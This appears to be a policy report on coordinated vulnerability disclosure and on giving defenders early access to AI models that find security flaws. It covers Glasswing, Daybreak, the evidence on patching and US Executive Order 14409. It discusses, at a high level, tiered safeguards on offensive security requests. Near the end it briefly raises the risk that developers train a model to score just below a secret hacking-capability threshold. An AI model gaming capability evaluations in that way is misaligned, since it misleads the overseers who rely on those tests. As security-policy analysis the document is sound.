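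In 2012 Microsoft blamed a Chinese member of the scheme for leaking information about a critical Windows flaw, and in 2021 there were suspicions that another leak had preceded attacks on its email software, according to TecnetOne's *Microsoft tightens security after SharePoint attacks linked to China*. In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and compromised dozens of government agencies and companies. Microsoft investigated whether its early notices had leaked, and later restricted early warnings to Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The article does not report a finding that a member was responsible.

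The restrictions apply to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. A company under such a law cannot promise to keep a flaw secret. Microsoft kept these members in the scheme but now gives them general written descriptions instead of proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of the flaw, as Paganini (2025) explains in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. A description is less useful for writing and testing a detection rule, but it also leaves an attacker with more work.

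In Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code* (2025), Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro described the change as late but welcome and still considered the programme valuable to defenders. He is probably right about its value, since Microsoft publishes patches every month and a few leaks in 17 years must be weighed against all the notices that stayed secret. But the attacks that the early rules prevented are difficult to count, while the damage from a leak can be obvious.

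### Rules that put infrastructure first

Japan has a written rule for warning infrastructure operators before the public. It is in IPA's *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップガイドライン* (2022), which guides a national disclosure scheme that began in 2004. Researchers report flaws to IPA, a government-backed technology agency. A separate body, JPCERT/CC, then contacts the vendor and agrees a publication date, usually aiming for 45 days.

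If a flaw seems especially dangerous to essential services, JPCERT/CC may consult IPA and the vendor and then warn government bodies and infrastructure operators early. The guideline allows this, in translation, "between the creation of a countermeasure and the date of general publication". Operators therefore receive the flaw together with a patch or another way of avoiding it. In return they must meet three conditions:

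- They keep the information secret within their own organisation.
- They make sure that their contractors, such as the firms that build and secure their systems, also keep it secret.
- They use it only to protect the infrastructure concerned.

JPCERT/CC has used the rule regularly since April 2018. By the end of June 2026 it had sent 101 priority notices, 56 to the electric power sector and 45 to government bodies, according to IPA's quarterly statistical report, *ソフトウェア等の脆弱性関連情報に関する届出状況* (2026). The total was 87 at the end of 2025, according to IPA's *情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会* (2026), so the 14 notices in the first half of 2026 came at about two and a half times the earlier average rate. The notices may cover fewer than 101 separate flaws, since power companies and government could have received notices about the same one.

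Hospitals, water suppliers and banks are also eligible because they are on the national list of critical sectors that the rule uses, but the figures show no notices to any of them. This may be because Japan's few large power companies can meet the secrecy conditions much more easily than thousands of hospitals can. The statistics show that a coordinator can run such a scheme for eight years, but they count only notices sent, not how many days of warning operators had or whether they finished patching in time.

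In the United States, CERT/CC's disclosure policy is looser. It allows CERT/CC to tell critical-infrastructure sites about a flaw before publication if it believes they are at risk. There is no public tally of its use comparable to IPA's. The policy also depends on someone telling CERT/CC about the flaw, and nobody told it about Meltdown and Spectre before they were made public, so it could not warn operators.

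After Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project adopted a written policy that gives operators no special treatment. It shares the details of serious flaws privately with makers of operating systems that include OpenSSL, and tells everyone else only when a patch is coming and how serious the flaw is. In October 2022, it gave the public a week's notice of a patch for a flaw it rated critical, then downgraded the flaw to "high" when it released the details. A hospital could use that week to find out which of its systems ran OpenSSL and to keep staff free to install the patch. The notice did not describe the flaw, so it could not leak anything useful to attackers.

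### How many people can keep a secret?

The obvious reason for leaving operators out is that a longer list is more likely to leak. Suppose that each of *n* recipients has the same small chance *p* of leaking on any given day, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives for *t* days is

(1 − p)^(n × t).

If *p*, the chance that any one organisation leaks the secret on a given day, is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), 20 vendors have about an 82 per cent chance of keeping it for 100 days. Telling 2,000 operators one day ahead carries the same risk, but if they are told a week ahead, the chance of secrecy falls to about 25 per cent. This favours telling vendors early, because they are few and need time to write the patch, and telling operators only once they have something to install, which is the order Japan's rule follows.

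The model leaves out two factors that mattered in the cases. First, some recipients are more careful than others, so who is told can matter more than how many are told. The companies working on Meltdown and Spectre kept the flaws secret for seven months, while a single firm that Kaminsky had briefed revealed the flaw he had found. Second, someone who was not told can find the same flaw, as Codenomicon did. If only vendors are told during a long embargo, operators are exposed to that risk without knowing it.

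A short list is not necessarily unfair to the organisations left off it, because some recipients can protect many others. CloudFlare could protect thousands of websites by patching its own servers, and members of Microsoft's programme can protect customers who have never heard of the programme. A rural hospital may benefit more from a warning to its security supplier than from one to its own IT department. But this works only if recipients are chosen for how many people they can protect. Cisco and Juniper would have been strong candidates on that basis during Heartbleed, but nobody warned them early.

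### Why an AI model is harder to handle

In each of these cases the defenders knew which repair they were waiting for. Kaminsky had found one flaw in one protocol, so he could identify the vendors, agree on a repair and set a date. The developer of a new AI model can't tell every affected vendor because it doesn't yet know who they are, and no single patch will finish the work. Somebody therefore has to choose a date to end the early-access period, with an unknown number of flaws still unrepaired.

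When Matasano published the details of Kaminsky's DNS flaw, it gave away everything that mattered. By contrast, if one recipient of an AI model's findings leaks a single flaw, the other flaws stay secret and the rest of the programme can continue, though a leak of the model itself would be far worse.

The number of patches is a problem even if nothing leaks. Microsoft fixed 621 flaws in July 2026, according to Trend Micro's *2026年7月 セキュリティアップデート解説* (2026), which calls the scale of that month's updates unprecedented. In Japan, reports of flaws in software products rose from 63 in the second quarter of 2025 to 182 a year later, and unfinished cases grew from 2,348 to 2,649. IPA does not say how much of this is due to AI. But a system that sent ten priority notices in a quarter would struggle to handle the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic's researchers said Mythos Preview had found.

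In *大量パッチ時代の脆弱性対応*, a talk on handling vulnerabilities in an age of mass patches, IPA analyst Shuji Kawaguchi gave his personal view that this kind of overload is likely (Kawaguchi, 2026). He warns that IPA and JPCERT/CC could stop functioning if people have to process every report by hand. He also warns that operators could receive fixes from several vendors at once and have to interrupt services that normally run day and night. He recommends that each sector agree on which flaws to fix first and accept that some will wait.

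He also thinks there is now almost no time between the publication of a flaw and working attack code, because AI can write the code so quickly. In 2008 operators had 15 days between the release of the DNS patch and the publication of attack code, which a competent operator could use to install the patch. If that interval is now hours, operators need patches before publication much more than they did then. But an early patch also gives any dishonest recipient the same extra time to prepare an attack.

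Kawaguchi's further concern for countries outside the West is that researchers are likely to check popular Western software before products that only Japanese organisations use. Meltdown affected almost everyone, so the largest companies had their own reasons to repair it. They have much less reason to look for flaws in a program that a few dozen Japanese hospitals use. Kawaguchi suggests choosing which software to check by its importance in the domestic market, and working with the contractors who build and maintain operators' systems.

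## What has early access for defenders achieved so far?

Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders AI models for security work that the companies' public models mostly refuse to do. Large software companies with access to Anthropic's model have published many more flaws in their own products, apparently without taking longer to fix them. Maintainers of free software have patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. There are hardly any figures for hospitals and utilities.

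### Who got access, and when?

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with twelve launch partners. JPMorganChase was the only bank. The others were Anthropic, the Linux Foundation, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and seven technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. It promised participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

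About 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries joined the programme on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, which the first group had largely lacked. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a supplier of hospital software might affect that many, but an attack on a rural hospital could not.

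The two announcements were 56 days apart, but the operators' delay was longer. When Anthropic launched the programme, it said many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If that means three to five weeks, the large technology firms started 11 to 13 weeks before most power, water and health organisations could. The newcomers also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, which would have added to the wait.

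Starting with vendors made sense, but many of the organisations that joined in June were also vendors, some probably in industries missing from the first group. If the maker of the hospital's pharmacy program was among them, it lost two to three months it could have spent looking for the missing length check.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two tiers that OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had since 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that stop the public from using it for much security work. OpenAI recommends this tier to most defenders, for jobs such as reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for riskier work, including writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real.

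The tiers differ greatly in which requests the models will complete. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of these requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent with Blue access and 1.5 per cent without it. A water utility would seldom need to make such a request itself, but a security firm testing the utility's defences might. In a separate scheme, OpenAI lets security firms use the models on their customers' behalf. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the customer never gets direct access. This could suit a hospital with a two-person IT department, if it can afford the security firm.

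OpenAI turned to smaller operators on 3 September, when it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profit groups and open-source maintainers. OpenAI aims to use the full amount within six months. The sum is ten times what Anthropic promised in April, but each company sets the price of the product it gives away, so neither figure shows how much help defenders got.

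Anthropic widened its own offer in the same period. In August it made the security capabilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, available through security firms and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers and infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 8 October Anthropic launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to companies that protect operational technology (Anthropic, 2026).

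The eleven founding partners of the October programme include Rockwell Automation and Hitachi, which make industrial equipment, and Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialise in securing it. These firms know how a pump or a turbine behaves when someone changes its software, which a general software company may not. The programme started six months after Glasswing, but two of its partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had access to Mythos Preview from the start of Glasswing.

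### A temporary head start or a permanent tier?

A patching window is supposed to end when the public gets the model. Glasswing never had an end date, because Anthropic said at launch that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public. It hoped instead to release similarly capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous uses.

By October Anthropic was offering its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but its safeguards block most security work. Claude Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass Anthropic's checks. Version 5.2 of both came out on 9 November, and Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes them as the same underlying model. With that version, defenders therefore got permission to use abilities that Anthropic tries to keep from everyone else, but they did not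 get the model before the public did.

Other changes point to a permanent arrangement. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access to current and future models for vetted security professionals. Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access level. OpenAI's Daybreak works in much the same way, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public with its filters on.

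Permanent tiers help slow organisations. Under a 90-day window, a pump manufacturer that applied on day 80 would have ten days before attackers could use the same model. Under the tiered system, it can apply in November and still have a better tool than most attackers, as long as Fable's safeguards hold. But nobody has promised the restricted abilities to those who fail the checks or never apply. The public model may indefinitely refuse legitimate requests from a hospital's security staff, and a private company decides whether they qualify for the restricted one.

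Defenders' advantage is temporary because Anthropic controls only its own models. In June, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's restrictions can't stop attackers from using those models. The two tiers of access may last for years, but defenders should plan as if they will lose their lead by the end of 2027.

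### Did companies with access find more flaws?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the most detailed evaluation of Glasswing so far, analyses public records of about 177,000 flaws disclosed since January 2024. Most of the records come from the CVE list, an international catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a number and usually names the affected vendor. Vendors tend to publish an entry together with the patch, so the catalogue roughly shows what they have repaired.

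Counting flaws before and after the launch would not be enough, because other AI tools were improving too. Mosk needed companies that could not have used Mythos Preview. He chose 267 Chinese ones, since Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models months earlier. He then compared their growth in disclosures with the growth at 13 Glasswing companies, the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison runs from six months before the launch to six months after it. In simplified form, the equation is

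log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access,

where N is the number of flaws published in one company's products in one month. The "firm" term allows for lasting differences between companies, since Microsoft always discloses more than a maker of home routers. The "month" term allows for anything that affected all of them at once. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing company from the month it joined and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to N keeps the logarithm defined in months when a company disclosed nothing.

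The coefficient β, which Mosk estimated at 0.784, measures how much more the Glasswing companies' disclosures grew than the Chinese companies' did. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, companies with access disclosed roughly 120 per cent more flaws than they would have if their numbers had followed the Chinese trend. They had averaged 29 a month each, and the estimate implies about 36 more.

The increase included serious flaws. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 per cent. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a password roughly doubled. AI is known to be good at finding memory errors, such as the missing length check in the pharmacy example, because a crash confirms the find. But disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much.

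Companies could also have produced a jump in disclosures by publishing old reports they had held back. Mosk tested this by measuring the delay between reserving a catalogue number, which a vendor usually does after confirming a flaw, and publishing the entry. The median delay at Glasswing companies fell from 75 days to 22, which is evidence against a release of old reports. It does not prove that companies repaired flaws faster, because a company that finds its own flaw might reserve the number only once the patch is ready.

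Mosk measured repair times directly using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a scheme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing companies did not become slower at fixing the flaws it sent them, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Makers of Linux systems, who had to pass the patches on to their own users, still took a median of one day to do so. Both results cover only flaws that became public, so even a large backlog of confirmed flaws waiting for an engineer would not appear in either set of records.

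### How far can the comparison be trusted?

Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers as partners, and they had the staff and money to act on what the model found. They might have pulled ahead of Chinese companies in 2026 even without early access, perhaps by using other AI tools more aggressively. Three checks make this less likely to explain the whole rise. The two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the partners got access. Mosk found no effect when he treated April 2025 as the start of the programme. Leaving out any one of the Glasswing companies hardly changed the result.

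Using Chinese companies as the comparison causes other problems. China's rules on reporting flaws to the government, in force since 2021, also restrict what researchers may tell organisations abroad. A constant difference in rules would not bias the estimate, because the method compares only changes, and Mosk found no sign that disclosure in China became stricter around the launch. But the Chinese companies are also much smaller. Even the 27 best-known ones averaged five flaws a month, and when Mosk used only those 27, the estimated rise fell from 120 to about 90 per cent. Adding Russian companies, which Anthropic also bars, made no difference, but they had published only ten flaws in the whole period.

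Mosk separately compared the Glasswing partners with 26 large companies from outside China, including security firms, chip makers and banks. These companies resemble the partners more closely than the Chinese companies do, but some may have joined the programme in June, so the comparison stops in May. It gives a coefficient of 0.339, or a rise of about 40 per cent, and the evidence for it is weaker. The figure is probably smaller partly because the comparison ends in May, since the gap with the Chinese companies was also fairly small in April and May and grew over the summer.

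The companies' own staff account for only a third of the increase in flaws found, or two fifths if flaws with no named finder count as theirs. If access to Mythos Preview caused the rise, staff should have found most of the extra flaws. Their finds rose eightfold, from about 4 to 32 a month per company, but reports from outsiders also roughly tripled. Some of the outside reports may have come from Anthropic's own scans, or from one partner searching another's code. Others probably came from people using public AI models, and those would not be a result of Glasswing.

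On this evidence, Mythos Preview probably helped these companies find substantially more flaws, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 120 per cent.

### What happened to outside researchers?

Independent researchers search companies' software for flaws and earn a payment, or bug bounty, for each valid report. They had no access to Mythos Preview, and from April they were competing with vendors that did. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024. He compared those who had worked mostly on Glasswing companies' software with those who had worked on other software.

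After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing companies' code each reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history. They also each reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and were no more likely to stop working altogether. Total outside reports to Glasswing companies still rose, because newcomers more than made up for the people who left.

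This shift could help operators whose vendors never got the model. If a researcher switches from examining Windows to examining hospital software, the hospital gets some of Glasswing's benefit indirectly. But Mosk does not show which vendors gained, and bounty hunters have little reason to study a product whose maker pays no bounty. The decline was also small, at about one flaw every two years for researchers who had done more than half their work on Glasswing code, and part of it may have begun before the launch.

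### Are attackers exploiting fewer flaws?

More disclosures could have made attacks more common, since criminals learn from each one about a flaw that some users have not yet patched. Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese companies. The share that attackers were already exploiting on publication day fell by about 70 per cent.

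The number of exploited flaws did not change, so these figures do not show a large drop in attacks. If attackers use 6 out of 400 published flaws, the share is 1.5 per cent. If vendors then find and publish 400 more that no attacker knew about, the share halves to 0.75 per cent, although attackers are still using the same six. Similarly, the Glasswing companies together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

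The result is still mildly good news, because the extra disclosures did not visibly lead to extra attacks. Attackers had the opportunity, since working exploit code was public for about two thirds more of the companies' flaws than before. The data can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but a smaller rise or a fall could easily have gone unnoticed.

The comparison with Chinese companies is especially fragile here because security firms detect attacks on Chinese products much later, at a median of 175 days after publication. Only eight of the Chinese companies' flaws in the main comparison period were known to have been attacked within three months. The fall relative to the 26 large companies from outside China was statistically significant over three months but not over one. Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established".

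If Glasswing is preventing attacks, the clearest sign would be fewer zero-days, as vendors remove flaws before criminals find them. A fall could take a while to appear, because attackers had probably prepared many of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the programme began. The Glasswing companies have only about four zero-days a month, so even a substantial fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

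### Thousands of reports, hundreds of patches

By early June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 companies. The two figures cover slightly different organisations, but the gap suggests that most of the serious flaws had not yet been patched, or at least not yet published.

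A well-prepared vendor can fix flaws quickly. The April release from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, contained 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Mozilla has its own security engineers, controls the code and can send updates straight to users' computers. The maker of a drug pump, by contrast, has to validate each change and then wait for hospitals to install it.

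Open-source software depends on much smaller teams. Anthropic searches this software itself and publishes running totals, which The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reported for May and Anthropic (2026) updated on its public dashboard in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
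| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because far more new flaws were reported than patched. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers may still have been within the usual 90 days allowed for a patch. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported.

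A shortage of people to check, report and repair the flaws the model finds now limits the process more than the model does, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down to give them more time to write patches. Others asked for everything at once, including findings that no human had checked. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends open-source projects automated reports and suggested fixes without human review. Projects get their reports sooner but have to filter out the mistakes themselves.

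The security firm VulnCheck thinks this moves the work onto the people Glasswing was meant to help. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Of its 7,349 entries, he counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. He found only 217 marked as fixed, 15 of them new since September.

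Garrity's count of fixes is about a third of Anthropic's, although both cover almost the same number of reports. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once it learns that a maintainer has released a fix, and the ledger may be slower to record fixes. Even by Anthropic's count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known patch. Both counts cover only the part of Glasswing in which Anthropic searched open-source software, and leave out what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products.

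Garrity's complaint about quality is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, and it excludes the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

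One experienced maintainer's results may not be typical, since curl has been examined more closely than most programs. Mythos Preview found some important flaws in other software. In wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, it found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, which would have let a criminal set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. Overall, the model seems to find many serious flaws, but it also reports enough false or duplicate ones to use up much of the time maintainers need for repairs.

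Maintainers may soon face more pressure. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws, but it would give small projects only a third of the usual time to fix them.

### What has reached hospitals and utilities?

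Hospitals and utilities benefit indirectly when Microsoft or Cisco fixes a product they use, but they also have more patches to install. If 13 vendors publish 470 extra flaws a month, a hospital that was already behind on patching will probably fall further behind. Whether it ends up safer depends on how fast it can install the patches.

Mosk's records cannot settle this, because they show when a vendor released a fix, not when anyone installed it. They also leave out most of what an operator does. For example, a water company that used Mythos Preview to find and fix a badly configured server would have greatly reduced its risk without adding an entry to the CVE list. His 13 companies included one bank, JPMorganChase, and no hospitals or utilities. No comparable study covers the power, water and health organisations that joined in June, and outside researchers cannot easily do one because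 Anthropic did not publish their names.

The companies have mostly reported how much help they have offered. OpenAI reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and a meeting of utilities that together serve more than half the US population. Anthropic says it has offered models and technical support to more than half of US states (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). An offer to a state government may not lead to any repairs, and a utility can attend a meeting without changing anything on its network.

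The closest thing to a result from operators comes from American water systems. After recent attacks on some of them, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access to Daybreak, and technical help. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code and settings, develop patches, and confirm that the patches worked, without interrupting water service. This suggests operators can use these models safely when they have help. But OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities or flaws were involved, and the help came after the attacks had begun.

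OpenAI is now testing a more regular arrangement with MS-ISAC, an American organisation that shares security information and support among thousands of public bodies, including utilities and public hospitals. The pilot gives a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders access to the models, training and practical help. If it works, a small utility could get help through an organisation it already knows, without having to apply to an AI company and learn to run the model alone.

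Anthropic conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Its infrastructure programme starts with a small group of security and engineering firms to learn which methods work in practice. The questions that matter most to the operators those firms serve are who will pay for the computing, and how the firms will test and install fixes without interrupting the supply of water or power. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that both are unclear.

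## What does the US executive order offer hospitals, banks and utilities?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies to help small infrastructure operators get AI security tools. It also sets up a government clearinghouse for software flaws and a voluntary process for choosing who gets a powerful model early. It doesn't guarantee early access to any hospital, bank or utility, and it sets no length for the patching window. The order's 30-day period is for the government's own use of the model, though many news reports described it as a wait before public release.

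### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April led to the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Community bankers worried about defending themselves while large banks got early access, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*.

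The White House briefly considered something stricter than a voluntary scheme. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a licence for AI models similar to the approval that new medicines need. But the draft order that Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described on 8 May did not require approval.

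Reports then disagreed about how long the government would have to review a model. Axios' *Scoop*, published in the week of the planned signing, said developers would share their models "at least 90 days before public release" and also give certain infrastructure providers access. In CNN's *White House postpones executive order on AI*, Gold and Holmes described a review of up to 90 days. The full draft, which the technology site Gizmodo later published in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, shows that "up to" is correct.

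The leaked draft also differed from most reports on when the 90 days ended. In the draft, they ran until the developer released the model to "other trusted partners", which could be well before the public got it. Axios may have relied on a description of an earlier version. The draft did not guarantee infrastructure providers a place among these partners, whom developers and the government would choose together.

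Gold and Holmes cite two people with knowledge of the discussions, who said some of the AI companies involved preferred a much shorter review period, "such as 14 days". Their report is the best evidence for the 14-day figure, which other outlets repeated at second hand. TRT World's *Trump drops AI oversight order after Silicon Valley pushback*, a story from the news agency AFP, credits the figure to The Information and other media and attributes the demand to tech companies in general. Neither article names the companies.

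Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, had called him to object. According to Gizmodo, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory.

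It is less clear who else persuaded him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Meta said the conversations came only after Trump had decided.

The objection to 90 days had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that a developer that took part would release its model later than one that did not. They also cited Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. Chilson is at the Abundance Institute. At that pace, government testers would have had to review several models at once.

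Senior aides revived the order within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who worked with Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Trump approved the new version on the evening of 1 June, and aides finished the text the next morning. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit and the voluntary framework, against people who wanted a mandatory one. But the May draft was already voluntary, so on that point he preserved the existing text.

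According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the only significant difference between the draft and the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the length of the review. A comparison of the two texts supports this view. The clause about rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities is almost identical in both.

### Help with getting tools

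That clause, section 2(c)(iii), is the only part of the order that names hospitals, banks or utilities. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security until 2 July to issue directives and guidance through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Among other things, these must "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". A covered frontier model is one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The help is for government agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators.

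This wording gives officials a lot of freedom. CISA could "facilitate access" by paying for a tool, negotiating a discount or publishing a list of suppliers. "Where appropriate" allows it to decide that a particular hospital should not have a covered model, which may be sensible if nobody there can supervise one. The clause also sets no deadline for access, so CISA could satisfy it by helping a hospital get a model a year after its public release, which would leave the hospital no patching window.

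CISA's binding operational directives bind only federal agencies, although government contracts often incorporate them, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The directives can't make an AI developer supply a hospital. The firm's lawyers still consider the clause notable because operators could get advanced models through the government. Whether that happens depends on CISA's guidance.

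The order provides no new money, and agencies can carry it out only with funds that Congress has made available. The White House budget office had to look for existing grants, but only for applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws, which would not pay for another technician to install patches at a hospital. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Safa Shahwan Edwards of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the clause but warned that many of these organisations lack the capacity to use the tools. She saw no matching investment in training.

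Trade associations still welcomed the order. ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, thanked the administration for recognising them as critical infrastructure, and the Federation of American Hospitals praised the order's collaborative approach in *A critical step toward advancing innovation and strengthening cybersecurity* (2026). Being named may help these groups when they lobby CISA for support. AHA (2026), the American Hospital Association, described the clause as an instruction to agencies to issue guidance. This is more accurate than American Banker's headline that the order "gives small banks access to new AI models", which overstates what the order does.

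### Help with flaws and patches

Section 2(d) could do more for a small hospital, since installing a patch takes no skill with AI. The section gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with any AI companies and infrastructure operators willing to join. The clearinghouse must keep teams from duplicating or disrupting one another's scans, find and confirm flaws, rank repairs by urgency, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

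In the pharmacy example, the clearinghouse could arrange for someone to scan the pump manufacturer's program and confirm the missing length check. It could then press the manufacturer to repair the program quickly and help get the patch to every hospital that uses it. But it can't compel the manufacturer to take part, and the manufacturer still decides when the patch is ready. The order also doesn't tie the clearinghouse's work to any model's release date, so the repairs could easily come too late.

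Critics objected to putting the Treasury in charge of this work. In IST's *Rapid Reaction* (2026), Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology said that neither AI nor cybersecurity was among the Treasury's core strengths, and blamed the administration's cuts to cybersecurity agencies. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council feared confusion, since CISA and the standards agency NIST had already duplicated each other's work on cataloguing flaws. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren explains the choice more charitably, suggesting that the Treasury may be one of the few departments with the capacity left to do the job.

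The choice probably favours banks, which the Treasury knows far better than it knows hospitals or water utilities. The administration expected the financial sector to be among the main beneficiaries, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), which cites a statement by Bessent. However, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter asked how the clearinghouse would fit with FS-ISAC, through which financial companies already share warnings. The firm also noted that a 2015 law on sharing security information was due to expire on 30 September, which left companies unsure what legal protection they would have.

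### Which models count?

The order's early-access process applies only to covered frontier models. Section 3(a) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, decides which models meet it after consulting other officials.

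Publishing the tests could show attackers which abilities to look for and help developers train a model to score just below the threshold, but keeping them secret makes it harder for operators to prepare. The government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the clause does not mention operators. A hospital's security chief may not know whether the next model passed the threshold unless the developer or an official chooses to say so. WSGR Data Advisor notes that developers face uncertainty too, because the order sets no deadline for an answer and gives them little chance to dispute it.

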